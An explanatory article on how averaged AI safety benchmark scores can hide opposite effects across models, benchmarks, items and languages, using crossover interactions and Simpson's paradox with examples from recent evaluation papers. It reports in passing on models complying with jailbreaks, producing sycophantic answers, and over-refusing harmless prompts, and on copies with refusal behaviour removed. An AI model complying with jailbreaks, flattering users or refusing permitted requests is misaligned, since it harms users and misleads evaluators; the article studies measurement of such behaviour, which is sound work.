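# How average safety scores hide effects that run in opposite directions

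## What a robustness score averages and how opposite effects cancel

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts for checking how a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, handles risky requests. Some prompts ask for help with a crime, some invite the model to rely on a stereotype, and some only look dangerous, so refusing them is a mistake. Companies run benchmarks before they release a model, and universities and public institutes run them to compare models from different companies. Readers nearly always see an average, which may be a percentage for one benchmark, a single number for a group of benchmarks, or a figure for how far scores fall when the test changes slightly.

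An average change can hide opposite effects. Medical statisticians know this problem from drug trials, where a treatment can help some patients and harm others. Similarly, if a new answer format makes one model's responses safer and another's less safe, the average change across the two models can be zero. A reader who sees only that average could wrongly conclude that the format makes no difference.

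### From one response to a headline score

An item is a single test question or prompt. A scorer marks one response to each item as safe (1) or unsafe (0). The scorer is a program that compares the chosen letter with an answer key for multiple-choice items, and usually another language model, called a judge, for free text. Measured safety is the share of items with a safe response, so 400 safe responses to 500 items give 80%.

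That percentage depends on the test as much as on the model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that when one judge model was given twelve versions of its instructions, the share of DeepSeek V3's responses it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points (pp).

Benchmark scores then go into a composite. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford's public safety leaderboard combines five benchmarks: BBQ (58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias), SimpleSafetyTests (100 plainly unsafe requests), HarmBench (321 harmful requests), AnthropicRedTeam (38,961 attempts by people to draw out harmful answers) and XSTest (450 safe and unsafe prompts, used to test for needless refusals as well). Two judge models score each free-text response, and the leaderboard averages their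 scores. It then puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the unweighted mean of the five to get a headline score, the single averaged number that a leaderboard puts first.

Even on an unmodified test, an average score can hide large differences between its component scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the component scores from the leaderboard's October 2025 release. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.91, with 0.65 on HarmBench and at least 0.96 on each of the other four benchmarks.

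The 0.91 also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. A plain mean gives HarmBench a fifth of the total. Weighting by the number of items in each benchmark would give it about a third of one percent, and the same responses would score about 0.97. Neither rule is wrong. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) found a similar sensitivity inside single benchmarks. Cutting back the overrepresented subject areas changed aggregate scores substantially on benchmarks where performance was uneven across areas, and much less on the others.

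### From conditions to a robustness score

A robustness score measures how much results change when the test conditions change. A condition is the circumstances in which a test is run, such as the language of the prompts, the answer format, or the scaffold (software around a model that splits up tasks, calls tools or has answers reviewed). A factor is a feature of the test that the tester varies on purpose, and its levels are the two or more conditions being compared. For example, the factor "wording" could have the levels "original" and "reworded".

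One common robustness score is the average drop under perturbation, a small change to the prompt that shouldn't change the right answer. The tester scores each model on the original and altered items, subtracts, and averages the differences over all models. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) did this for 23 models on three benchmarks. These test capability rather than safety, but the arithmetic is the same. MMLU is a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. SQuAD has questions to be answered from a given passage, and AMEGA has open clinical questions, with up to 50 points for following medical guidelines.

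Kostić and colleagues altered the items in two ways. In the lexical version, a language model replaced words with synonyms. In the syntactic version, a parser picked out the parts of each sentence and a language model rearranged them, for instance from active to passive, while keeping the words. The average drops were these:

| Benchmark | Lexical change | Syntactic change |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 pp | 1.64 pp |
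| SQuAD (F1, a measure of word overlap) | 3.38 pp | 2.72 pp |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Part of the 7.72 pp drop may come from lost terminology. In one published example, the answer option "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a famous theory in psychology, became "Ladder of necessities". A person who had learned the theory by name might have trouble with that too.

On MMLU alone, the averages combine 46 individual changes, most of which resemble the average. Lexical rewording lowered the accuracy of 22 of the 23 models, by up to 10.2 pp. The exception, a tiny model that gained 0.3 pp, had originally answered only 13.3% of the questions correctly, which is worse than guessing among four options. The effects were less uniform on AMEGA, where syntactic changes raised the scores of five models, left two unchanged and lowered sixteen. None of the five gains was statistically significant,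 so a small drop in every model plus noise would be enough to explain them.

Rewording also changed the model rankings. Kostić and colleagues compared the rankings before and after rewording using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. On MMLU the order barely changed, with a tau of 0.98 for lexical changes and 0.99 for syntactic changes. Tau was lower on SQuAD (0.93 and 0.87) and AMEGA (0.89 and 0.87). Lexical changes to SQuAD moved GPT-4.1-Nano from 8th place to 12th, and syntactic changes moved GPT-OSS-120b from 14th to 9th.

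Other robustness scores use the same raw numbers differently. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports both the drop from the unaltered test to the worst altered version and the range between the best and worst versions. For Llama 3.1 8B under paraphrasing, the drop averaged 0.00 points across six benchmarks, while the range averaged 3.23 points. A reader who saw only the drop would think paraphrasing was harmless to that model. *Brittlebench* also reports that a single perturbation changed the ranking of six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in 63% of cases.

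*CreditAudit* (2026) reports each model's mean score and how much its scores fluctuate across different system instructions. This spread is never negative, so spreads cannot cancel when averaged. But a spread doesn't show direction, so a model whose responses get safer when the instructions change can have the same spread as one whose responses get less safe by the same amount.

### A pooled effect of exactly zero

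The whole problem fits into an invented example with two models and two conditions. Each cell holds measured safety.

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 65% | −15 pp |
| Model B | 50% | 65% | +15 pp |
| Mean | 65% | 65% | 0 pp |

The bottom right cell is what statisticians call the main effect of the condition. *Chapter 4 Factorial experiments*, a text on experimental design, defines a main effect as the average response at a factor's high level minus the average at its low level, both taken over all the other factors. When the averages are taken over models, benchmarks or both, the more usual name in AI evaluation is the pooled effect.

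An interaction is a difference in one factor's effect across levels of another. Moving to Condition 2 has an effect of −15 pp on A and +15 pp on B, so the interaction is 30 pp while the main effect is zero. Because the effect changes sign between the models, this is a crossover interaction. A leads B by 30 points in Condition 1 and ties with it in Condition 2, so the models' ranking does not reverse in this table.

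For any number of models, with weights w that are positive and add up to 1, and with Δ for each model's own effect:

pooled effect = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ

With equal weights, the pooled effect in the table is ½ × (−15) + ½ × 15 = 0. If model A counts for 60% of the average, the same responses give a pooled effect of −3 pp, and the change looks harmful. If model B counts for 60%, they give +3 pp, and the change looks helpful. Weights can also become unequal without anyone intending it. If a tester adds two near-copies of model B to the sample, perhaps because its developer released three sizes, that family gets three quarters of the weight and the pooled effect becomes +7.5 pp.

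If the weights are the same in both conditions, the pooled effect lies between the smallest and largest individual effects, so it cannot have the opposite sign from all of them. If the mix of models or items differs between the conditions, Simpson's paradox becomes possible, where a comparison goes one way in every subgroup and the other way when the subgroups are pooled.

An average effect of zero can come from individual effects of 0 and 0, or from −1 and +1. If model A starts at 80% and model B at 50%, it can even come from effects of −50 and +50 points, with A falling to 30% and B rising to 100%. Running ten times as many items narrows the uncertainty around the pooled zero, but readers still can't tell how much the effects differ between models unless someone reports the spread.

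### Cancellation between models, benchmarks and items

When a robustness score averages over models, benchmarks and items, opposite effects can cancel at any of those steps, and the remedy depends on the step at which they cancel.

Real differences between models follow the pattern in the invented table, but less neatly. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with compressed copies of the kind people run on laptops, which store each weight in only 4 bits. The compressed Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) 10.3 pp less often than the original. The compressed Qwen3-4B complied 3.8 pp more often, though that shift did not survive correction for multiple tests. In a second setting, where Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, the compressed Qwen2.5-3B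 produced harmful content 6.2 pp more often, while the other two models shifted by 0.0 and −1.6 pp. The pooled shift across all three was about +1.5 pp and no longer statistically significant, more because the effect was diluted than because opposite effects cancelled. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a much starker contrast, with shifts of −16.8 pp for one model and +18.8 pp for another on the same items under the same scaffold.

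Opposite effects can cancel across benchmarks even when only one model is tested. *OPIUM* (2026) reports tests of a safeguard that adds a "refusal vector" to a model's internal activations, pushing it toward declining. With the safeguard on, Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with harmful requests fell from 32.50% to 14.06%, but its rate of full answers to harmless but suspicious-looking prompts also fell, from 56.29% to 38.36%. One benchmark therefore improved by 18.4 percentage points and the other worsened by 17.9. An equal-weight average of the two would rise by about 0.3 points, making the safeguard appear to have almost no effect.

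Composites of that kind are in actual use. *SLIM* (2026), on a method for merging models, computes a balanced safety score as

(refusal rate on harmful prompts + 100 − refusal rate on benign prompts) / 2

Including harmless prompts in the score makes sense, because a model tested only on harmful ones could score well by refusing everything. But if refusal rates rise equally on both kinds of prompt, the score doesn't change. A model scores 50 whether it refuses every prompt or none.

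In Kostić and colleagues' data, the relation between model size and robustness also cancels out when averaged across benchmarks. Larger models lost more accuracy under lexical changes on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and drop) but less on SQuAD and AMEGA (−0.47 and −0.67). The mean of the three correlations is −0.10, which isn't close to the correlation on any of the benchmarks. The MMLU correlation is presumably due in part to a floor effect, because the smallest models were already near or below chance there and had little accuracy to lose.

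The third place is inside one model's score on one benchmark. *HiFA4* (2026), on low-precision arithmetic for language models, gives the identity:

change in accuracy = (items gained − items lost) / number of items

Gains are items the altered model gets right and the original got wrong, and losses are the reverse. A model can have hundreds of each without its rate changing. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gives an example in which gains and losses almost completely cancel, from a study of reward models, which score other models' answers. After compression to 4 bits, one of the reward models decided 119 of 2,985 comparisons differently, with 60 losses and 59 gains, and its accuracy changed by 0.03 points.

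Kaya found the same on a safety outcome. With the opening words supplied, compression to 4 bits changed the judge's label for 18.5% of the 562 prompts given to Llama-3.2-3B, but the net shift was 0.0 pp because 52 labels changed in each direction. Kaya warns against concluding that compression rewrote the model's safety behaviour and the average hid it, because copies at 8 bits also changed many labels, even though they assign almost the same probabilities to text as the originals. In the three models, these copies changed 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the labels, with net shifts of +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 pp. Many replies are close to the line between complying and refusing, so a tiny disturbance can change their labels in either direction. A count of changed labels therefore mixes real opposite effects with instability.

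Asking each question many times can separate real effects on individual questions from noise. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put 198 graduate-level science questions to GPT-4o, now an old model, 100 times with each of two wordings, one opening with "Please" and the other with "I order you". On one question, "Please" did 61 pp better than "I order you", and on another it did 63 pp worse. These are the most extreme differences among the 198 questions, but their 95% confidence intervals, 49 to 70 pp and 52 to 73 pp, are far from zero. Across the whole set, the two wordings did not differ significantly. The same change in wording can therefore have opposite effects on different questions, and asking each question only once cannot distinguish these effects from noise.

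### Effects that differ in size and effects that differ in sign

An average misleads in different ways depending on what varies among the results it combines. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on ordinary HarmBench prompts and again after adding strings of text designed to break down refusals. Scores were 25.9% worse on average with the added text. The declines ranged from about 10% for GPT-4o mini to about 56% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the average poorly predicts the size of the decline for either model. But all nine models got worse, so the average correctly reflects the direction of the effect for each of them.

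In *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, an article on clinical trials, White and Elbourne (2005) call an interaction quantitative when the treatment helps all subgroups, or harms all of them, to different degrees. An interaction is qualitative when the treatment helps one subgroup and is useless or harmful in another. A crossover interaction is a qualitative interaction in which the treatment helps one subgroup and harms another.

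The distinction matters partly because differences in size depend on how effects are measured. Suppose a safeguard cuts one model's unsafe responses from 40% to 20% and another's from 10% to 5%. The effects are 20 and 5 percentage points, which is an interaction, but they are identical as ratios because the safeguard halves both rates. White and Elbourne note that changing the effect measure can usually remove a quantitative interaction but never a qualitative one. In the invented table, A's safety falls and B's rises on any scale that ranks safer results higher.

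The stronger reason is practical. Suppose Condition 2 in that table is "with a safeguard switched on" and an organisation runs both models equally often. Average safety is 65% whether the safeguard is off for both models or on for both, so the pooled effect gives no reason to prefer either policy. Switching it on for B alone yields 80% and 65%, an average of 72.5%. An organisation with only the pooled figure would have no way to identify this 7.5 pp gain. If the safeguard had instead helped both models, by 20 pp and 5 pp, the average effect would have correctly favoured using it on both. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the medical counterpart, in which one treatment is better for some patients and the alternative is better for the rest. If the safeguard costs money or reduces usefulness, it is worth using only where the safety gain outweighs those drawbacks,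 which may be true for some models and not others even if it makes every model safer.

Someone choosing between models, rather than between safeguards, needs to know which model scores higher. That can change even when a new condition moves every model's score in the same direction. If model A's safety score drops from 80% to 60% and model B's from 70% to 68%, both have become less safe, but B is now the better choice. Kostić and colleagues found a similar change in rankings on SQuAD, where lexical rewording lowered the scores of all 23 models and GPT-4.1-Nano fell four places.

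## How Simpson's paradox reverses a comparison between models

Choosing between two models by their headline scores means comparing two averages. If the averages cover different mixes of items, the model with the lower score can be safer on every kind of item in the test, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

### Why a reversal needs unequal mixes

In this invented example, two models each respond to 100 items, some easy and some hard. Each fraction is the number of safe responses over the number of items.

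| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 19/20 (95%) | 48/80 (60%) | 67/100 (67%) |
| Model B | 72/80 (90%) | 10/20 (50%) | 82/100 (82%) |

Model A is safer than model B on both easy and hard items, but B scores 15 points higher overall because 80 of its items were easy, compared with 20 of A's. Few testers would set up such a comparison on purpose, but it can happen if some of a model's records go missing, or if the data come from real use and the two models have different users.

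For the general case, let aₖ and bₖ be the safety rates of A and B in subgroup k, and let uₖ and vₖ be the shares of each model's items that fall in that subgroup. Then

pooled A − pooled B = Σ uₖ(aₖ − bₖ) + Σ (uₖ − vₖ)bₖ

The first sum is A's average lead, weighted by A's own mix of items. The second is the effect of the difference in mix. In the example, the two sums are +9 and −24 points, for a total of −15.

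If the two models have the same mix, every uₖ equals vₖ and the second sum is zero. Only A's average lead remains, so a full reversal is impossible. The second sum is also zero if B does equally well in every subgroup, so a reversal requires the models to have different mixes and some subgroups to be harder for B than others.

A crossover interaction has no such requirement and can occur in a perfectly balanced experiment, like the invented one in the previous section. Giving every model the same items rules out a reversal between subgroups of those items, but not a crossover.

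Identical items don't guarantee identical weights for every kind of score, though. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that when a metric divides one total by another, the pooled ratio equals the average of the item-level ratios if every item has the same denominator or the same ratio. Accuracy meets the first condition because each item adds one to the denominator. Precision, the share of flagged items that deserved flagging, doesn't, because its denominator counts only the items a system flags. Two safety filters tested on the same prompts can therefore have precision scores based on different mixes of prompts. The same problem arises when a tester leaves out responses that a scoring program can't read.

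### From Yule to the Berkeley admissions data

The British statistician George Udny Yule described the underlying problem in *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics* (1903). He showed that two traits that are unrelated among men and among women separately can appear related when the two sets of records are combined.

Edward Simpson gave the problem its best-known form in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* (1951). In one of his examples, half of the treated patients survived (20 of 40), and so did half of the untreated patients (6 of 12). But treated patients survived at a higher rate than untreated ones among both men (8 of 13 against 4 of 7) and women (12 of 27 against 2 of 5), so it would be odd to call the treatment worthless.

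In the second story, a baby has dirtied some of the cards in a pack, and the question is whether court cards are red more often than plain cards are. Color and card type seem to be linked among the clean cards and among the dirty cards, but they are not linked in the whole pack, which obviously gives the right answer here. The numbers are the same in both stories, so an analyst can't decide from the numbers alone whether to split the data.

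The most famous real example comes from *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), by Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Within individual departments, the apparent bias against women largely disappeared, and a combined analysis that accounted for department found a small bias in their favour. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. The example doesn't meet the strict definition of Simpson's paradox, which would require women to have the higher admission rate in every department.

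### Gemini 3 Pro against Opus 4.6

A comparison in the October 2026 version of *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras's experiment on six models with and without scaffolds, reverses for a similar reason. In one table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a higher pooled safety rate without a scaffold (89.6%) than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (85.2%).

The Opus figure covers four tests: 800 questions from BBQ, 817 from TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench (mostly harmless requests that a model should not refuse), and 500 sycophancy items, which check whether a model sides with whatever opinion the user expresses. The Gemini figure covers only the first three. Gringras excluded the Gemini sycophancy records because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them.

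Sycophancy was the hardest of the four tests. The other five models gave a non-sycophantic answer 33.8% of the time on average, while the averages on the remaining tests ranged from 74.5% to 90.8%. Opus did best of the five on sycophancy, at 49.0%, but that score still lowered its pooled rate, and nothing comparable lowered Gemini's.

The published rates and item counts allow a fairer comparison, though Gringras does not present this calculation. Opus's rate of 85.2% on 2,617 items is about 2,230 safe responses. Removing the sycophancy test, where 245 of 500 responses were safe, leaves about 1,985 out of 2,117, or 94%. Opus is therefore about four points ahead of Gemini on the three tests that both models took, rather than four behind.

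The lead also holds when the three tests are taken apart:

| | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Published pooled rate | 85.2% | 89.6% |
| The three shared tests | about 94% | 89.6% |
| BBQ and TruthfulQA together | about 95.5% | about 93.5% |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | about 88% | in the 70s |
| Sycophancy | 49.0% | no valid records |

Gemini's XSTest/OR-Bench rate is approximate because Gringras also excluded empty responses, which left between 1,980 and 2,055 Gemini records per configuration instead of 2,117. Depending on which tests lost records, the rate is between about 72% and 78%, well below Opus's in either case. Opus's lead on BBQ and TruthfulQA is much smaller, at roughly 32 answers out of 1,617, and a lead on the two combined doesn't guarantee a lead on each. Another run with 300 BBQ questions gives some support for a lead on that test, since Opus scored 96.3% and Gemini 93.7%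 in the baseline condition.

This is an extreme version of the mechanism behind Simpson's paradox, though not quite a textbook case, because the two models can't be compared on sycophancy. Sycophancy makes up 19% of Opus's items and none of Gemini's, and Opus leads in both groups where they can be compared. To equal Opus's 85.2% over all four tests, Gemini would need to score about 67% on sycophancy, 18 points above the best score of any model with valid records.

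An earlier version of the paper included the mislabelled records, and its pooled rates were 69.5% for Gemini and 85.1% for Opus. Removing those records was clearly right, but it changed what the average measured. Gemini's rate rose by 20 points and, by the same kind of arithmetic, about 15 of those points came from dropping the sycophancy items.

These results do not show that Opus is the safer model in general. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6 and warns that small choices about prompts and answer extraction may have favoured that model.

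### When to split the data

Simpson's two stories raise the question of when the split figures should guide a decision and when the pooled one should. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2014), the computer scientist Judea Pearl says the answer depends on what causes what. An analyst should split the data on a confounder, a variable that influences both which option a case receives and how the case turns out. An analyst measuring an option's total effect should not split on a variable that the option itself changes.

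After splitting on a confounder, the analyst puts the subgroups back together with the same weights for every option. For models this gives

safety of model m = Σ P(k) × P(safe | m, k)

where P(k) is the share of category k in the use that matters to the decision. If half of the items in the first invented example were easy, A would score 77.5% and B 70%. Other weights would give other scores, but A would stay ahead under any weights that both models share.

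Item category is the simplest case. Each question belongs to BBQ or the sycophancy test before any model answers it, and some categories are harder than others. If lost records make the mix of categories differ between models, the comparison should use separate scores for each category, so Opus and Gemini need to be compared test by test.

The language of a prompt usually works the same way. Suppose a company compares two models using logs of real conversations, and people who write in Swahili mostly use one of them. If both models are less safe in Swahili, that model will look worse than it is, so the company should compare the models within each prompt language. The language of the reply is different because it depends on the model. If one model answers many Swahili prompts in English, grouping by reply language would put those conversations in the English group, and the two models' groups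 would no longer contain comparable prompts.

The right choice also depends on what the company is deciding. Suppose it wants to know how many unsafe replies to expect after a launch, and the new model will attract more Swahili speakers. The change in language mix is then part of the launch's effect, and holding the mix fixed would leave that part out of the estimate.

### Splitting on what the model produced

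It is usually a bad idea to divide safety results by whether the model refused. In this invented example, two models receive the same 100 harmful requests. A refusal can still be unsafe if the model goes on to give dangerous details.

| | Refused | Answered | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78/80 safe (97.5%) | 10/20 safe (50%) | 88/100 safe |
| Model B | 20/20 safe (100%) | 56/80 safe (70%) | 76/100 safe |

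The pooled figures are the right guide here because the same requests lead to 12 unsafe responses from Model A and 24 from Model B, although B looks safer among both the refusals and the answers. Model A refuses nearly everything it recognises as harmful, so it answers only the best-disguised requests, and half of those answers are unsafe. B's answers include many easier cases that A would have refused. A full reversal is possible because each model divides the requests differently between refusals and answers, so the subgroup shares differ.

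Epidemiologists have found the same kind of reversal in data on birth weight. Babies of mothers who smoke die more often overall, but among babies with low birth weight, smokers' babies die less often. Smoking itself lowers birth weight, while a low-weight baby of a non-smoker is more likely to be small for a more serious reason, such as a birth defect, so the two groups of small babies aren't alike. An analyst who looked only at small babies might conclude that smoking protects them.

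Gringras's sycophancy data show how this can happen with models. One scaffold, called map-reduce, has a model break a question into sub-questions, answer them separately and combine the answers. Gringras sorted 2,473 model-item pairs by whether the sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions. Sycophancy was 4.3 percentage points lower with the scaffold than without it when the sub-questions left this information out, but 6.2 points higher when they included it.

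Gringras does not read the difference as causal, because the models wrote the sub-questions and may have mentioned politics mainly on items where the user's politics already had the strongest influence. Stripping such details from the sub-questions therefore might not make the scaffold safer. When the two groups are combined, non-sycophantic answers rise by only 0.24 pp.

Discarding responses can mislead in the same way, since it keeps one subgroup and ignores the other. With another scaffold, ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, the scoring program couldn't read 3.4% of Gemini's multiple-choice answers, up from 1.0%. Counting those answers as unsafe gives an effect of −1.6 pp, and leaving them out gives +0.6 pp. The second figure covers only the readable answers, and the scaffold affected which answers were readable.

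### Losses that appear only in ambiguous contexts

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) use Simpson's paradox to describe a different pattern. They asked whether training a model to be less biased about gender changes its answers about other groups, an effect known as bias spillover. They trained three small models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 3,847 gender questions from BBQ using direct preference optimization, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. They then compared each model's accuracy on BBQ's other categories, including age, religion and disability, before and after training.

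Half of BBQ's questions have an ambiguous context, where the passage doesn't contain the answer and the correct choice is some version of "unknown". The other half are disambiguated, meaning that the passage identifies the right person. With both halves pooled, accuracy rose in every category for all three models. But accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell in all three, with p below 0.001 each time:

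| Change in accuracy on physical appearance | Ambiguous | Disambiguated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.02 pp | +25.13 pp | +6.45 pp |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.34 pp | +20.25 pp | +2.98 pp |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.41 pp | +8.75 pp | +3.18 pp |

Llama also lost 5.63 percentage points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 3.98 points on those about disability. The disability loss (p = 0.011) would probably not be statistically significant after correcting for tests of nine untargeted categories in three models.

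Paraschou and colleagues write that their findings align with Simpson's paradox, in the sense that a pooled relationship reverses or disappears once the data are split by context. None of their results meets the strict definition, which requires accuracy to move one way in both contexts and the other way in the total. Accuracy on disambiguated questions rose in every category for every model, as did pooled accuracy. The physical-appearance results are a crossover interaction, in which the gain on disambiguated questions outweighed the loss on ambiguous ones.

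Balancing the test further wouldn't reveal the loss, because BBQ already has equal numbers of ambiguous and disambiguated questions, with 788 of each for physical appearance. The loss is visible only when results are reported separately for the two contexts.

Unequal weights play a small part in Mistral's results. Before training, the model often ignored the instruction to reply with a single letter, and the published rates leave out those unusable replies. It gave 757 valid answers to the ambiguous questions about physical appearance and 714 to the disambiguated ones. After training, it gave 787 and 788. Weighting the two contexts equally before and after training would raise the pooled gain from 6.45 to about 7.1 pp. Counting unusable replies as wrong would have a larger effect, shrinking the loss on ambiguous questions from 11.0 to about 7.6 pp. Llama and Qwen gave valid answers to all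 788 ambiguous questions both times, so their losses on these questions don't depend on how unusable replies are counted.

Two of Qwen's other baselines look like misprints. For sexual orientation, the table for ambiguous contexts shows a fall of 2.09 pp, but the pooled and disambiguated tables imply a fall of about 0.2 pp. For transgender questions, it shows a gain of 13.66 pp, but the other two tables imply a gain of about 0.7 pp. Neither baseline affects the physical-appearance results.

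It is less clear whether those results show more bias. A model gets an ambiguous question wrong by naming a person instead of choosing "unknown", and accuracy is the same whether that choice follows a stereotype or goes against it. Losses on ambiguous questions and gains on disambiguated ones would fit models that had simply become more likely to name someone.

The pooled improvement depends on BBQ's even split between ambiguous and disambiguated questions. Given the published changes for the physical appearance category, the overall effect on Llama would turn negative if more than about 59% of questions were ambiguous. The threshold is about 70% for Mistral and 78% for Qwen.

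## Reversals by language, safety training and other factors

The language of the prompt can raise measured safety for some models and lower it for others, although researchers expected the effect to run in only one direction. Studies from 2023 and 2024 had found that models were more likely to help with harmful requests in low-resource languages, such as Swahili and Javanese, which have relatively little training text.

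### English as the least safe language

Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford tested that expectation in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026). They used MultiJail, which has 315 English prompts, nearly all of them harmful requests, and translations into nine other languages. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four settings that vary how randomly a model chooses words, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, giving 1.9 million responses, and a judge model marked each response safe or unsafe.

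For 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest unsafe rate of all ten languages. The 22 were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, all four of DeepSeek's and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok had a large gap, especially in the versions that answer without reasoning first:

| Unsafe responses | English | Bengali | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 Grok configurations | 22.0% | 12.3% | 9.7 pp |
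| The 8 without reasoning | 35.4% | 18.8% | 16.6 pp |
| The 8 with reasoning | 10.0% | 6.8% | 3.2 pp |

OpenAI's GPT models followed the older pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, though their unsafe rates across all ten languages were only 4.2% to 6.6%. An item response model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the same data also separates Grok and DeepSeek from GPT and Claude.

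The figure of 22 overstates how many separate models reversed. A model's unsafe rate varied by at most 2.5 points across its settings, so counting four configurations of one model is close to counting the same model four times. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models. One of the models that reversed, from DeepSeek, gave unsafe responses only about 3% of the time, which leaves little room for a gap between languages.

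English also had the highest unsafe rate when Zhang and colleagues pooled all 61 configurations, even though another language was worse for 39 of them. Much of English's lead comes from Grok models, which make up 26% of the configurations. Their 7.4-point gap between English and Swahili adds about 1.9 points to the pooled gap. Someone reading the pooled rates would conclude that English is the riskiest language, which is wrong for every GPT and Gemini configuration tested.

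Grok's safer results in Swahili or Bengali could mean that it didn't understand the requests. To check, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search Grok's responses in English and three low-resource languages for signs of incomprehension, such as asking for a translation. It flagged about 2.2% of the responses in the low-resource languages, with the highest share in Javanese (4.0%). Excluding these responses changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point, and the rate in English remained 6.2 to 9.8 points higher than in the other three languages.

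This check would miss cases where a model gave a harmless answer because it understood the language but not the slang. Bad translations are a less likely explanation, because poorly translated prompts tended to get more unsafe verdicts than well-translated ones. That would make the other languages look worse relative to English.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test with 3,080 prompts from XSafety, a dataset that other researchers had built separately and that covers six languages not in MultiJail. They collected one response per prompt and left out eight Gemini configurations because of technical errors. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. The total stayed the same only because those 22 included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT configurations than in the first test.

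The reversal therefore extends beyond MultiJail, but the models that show it vary by dataset. Eight of the 12 GPT configurations were least safe in English on one dataset, and none were on the other. Some of that difference could be noise, since one response per prompt gives a much rougher measure than ten. The different set of languages could also matter, because English is compared only with the other languages in the test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently, but they have no tested explanation for the reversal.

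### The cost of safety training in different languages

Safety training can make a model less useful, for instance by teaching it to refuse harmless requests that look risky. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, asked whether this loss is greater for speakers of some languages than for speakers of others.

They compared four open-weight models with copies whose refusal behaviour had been removed. Each pair answered 300 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in English and five other languages, and a judge model chose the more helpful response. The safety cost in a language is the rate at which the judge preferred the copy:

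safety cost in language L = P(copy's response preferred | L)

A cost of 50% means the two versions were equally helpful on average. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the cost was in each language than in English.

| | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +16.1 | +5.6 | −6.0 | −1.8 |
| Vietnamese | +20.1 | +11.6 | +1.8 | −10.4 |
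| Arabic | +19.3 | +12.9 | +4.6 | −13.3 |
| Korean | +20.1 | +12.2 | +3.8 | −13.6 |
| Thai | +21.1 | +12.5 | −1.2 | −12.4 |
| Mean | +19.3 | +10.9 | +0.6 | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues write that non-English users "consistently bear a higher Safety Cost" than English users. That is true for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, though the size of the effect differs between them. But Qwen3's Safety Cost was lower in all five other languages than in English, and Llama-3.3's results were mixed. The mean difference from English across the four models is +5.1 points, and each model's own result is more than four points away from that mean.

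Judges often prefer longer responses, so Yoon and colleagues repeated the calculation using only pairs of similar length. The four means became +13.3, +8.0, −0.4 and −5.9. Only Llama's mean changed sign, and it had already been close to zero.

These figures measure usefulness, but the same four models' safety scores on MultiJail also shifted in different directions across languages. Llama-3.3 was less safe in all five other languages than in English, by 5.2 points on average. Qwen2.5 was safer in four of the five, by 1.5 points on average, but that is only about five of 315 prompts and could easily be noise.

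Yoon and colleagues explain Qwen3's smaller penalty outside English by saying that its safety mechanism fails to engage there. Their MultiJail results only weakly support this. Qwen3's unsafe rate was 72 points lower than its copy's in English, and 65 to 72 points lower in the other languages. If the mechanism had failed to engage in those languages, the gap should have been much smaller there.

The reversal itself has better support. Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. They then added 20,000 English safety examples to one version's data and 20,000 ordinary instructions to the other's. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. This result isn't very surprising, since all the safety examples were in English, and it doesn't show whether other model families would behave the same way.

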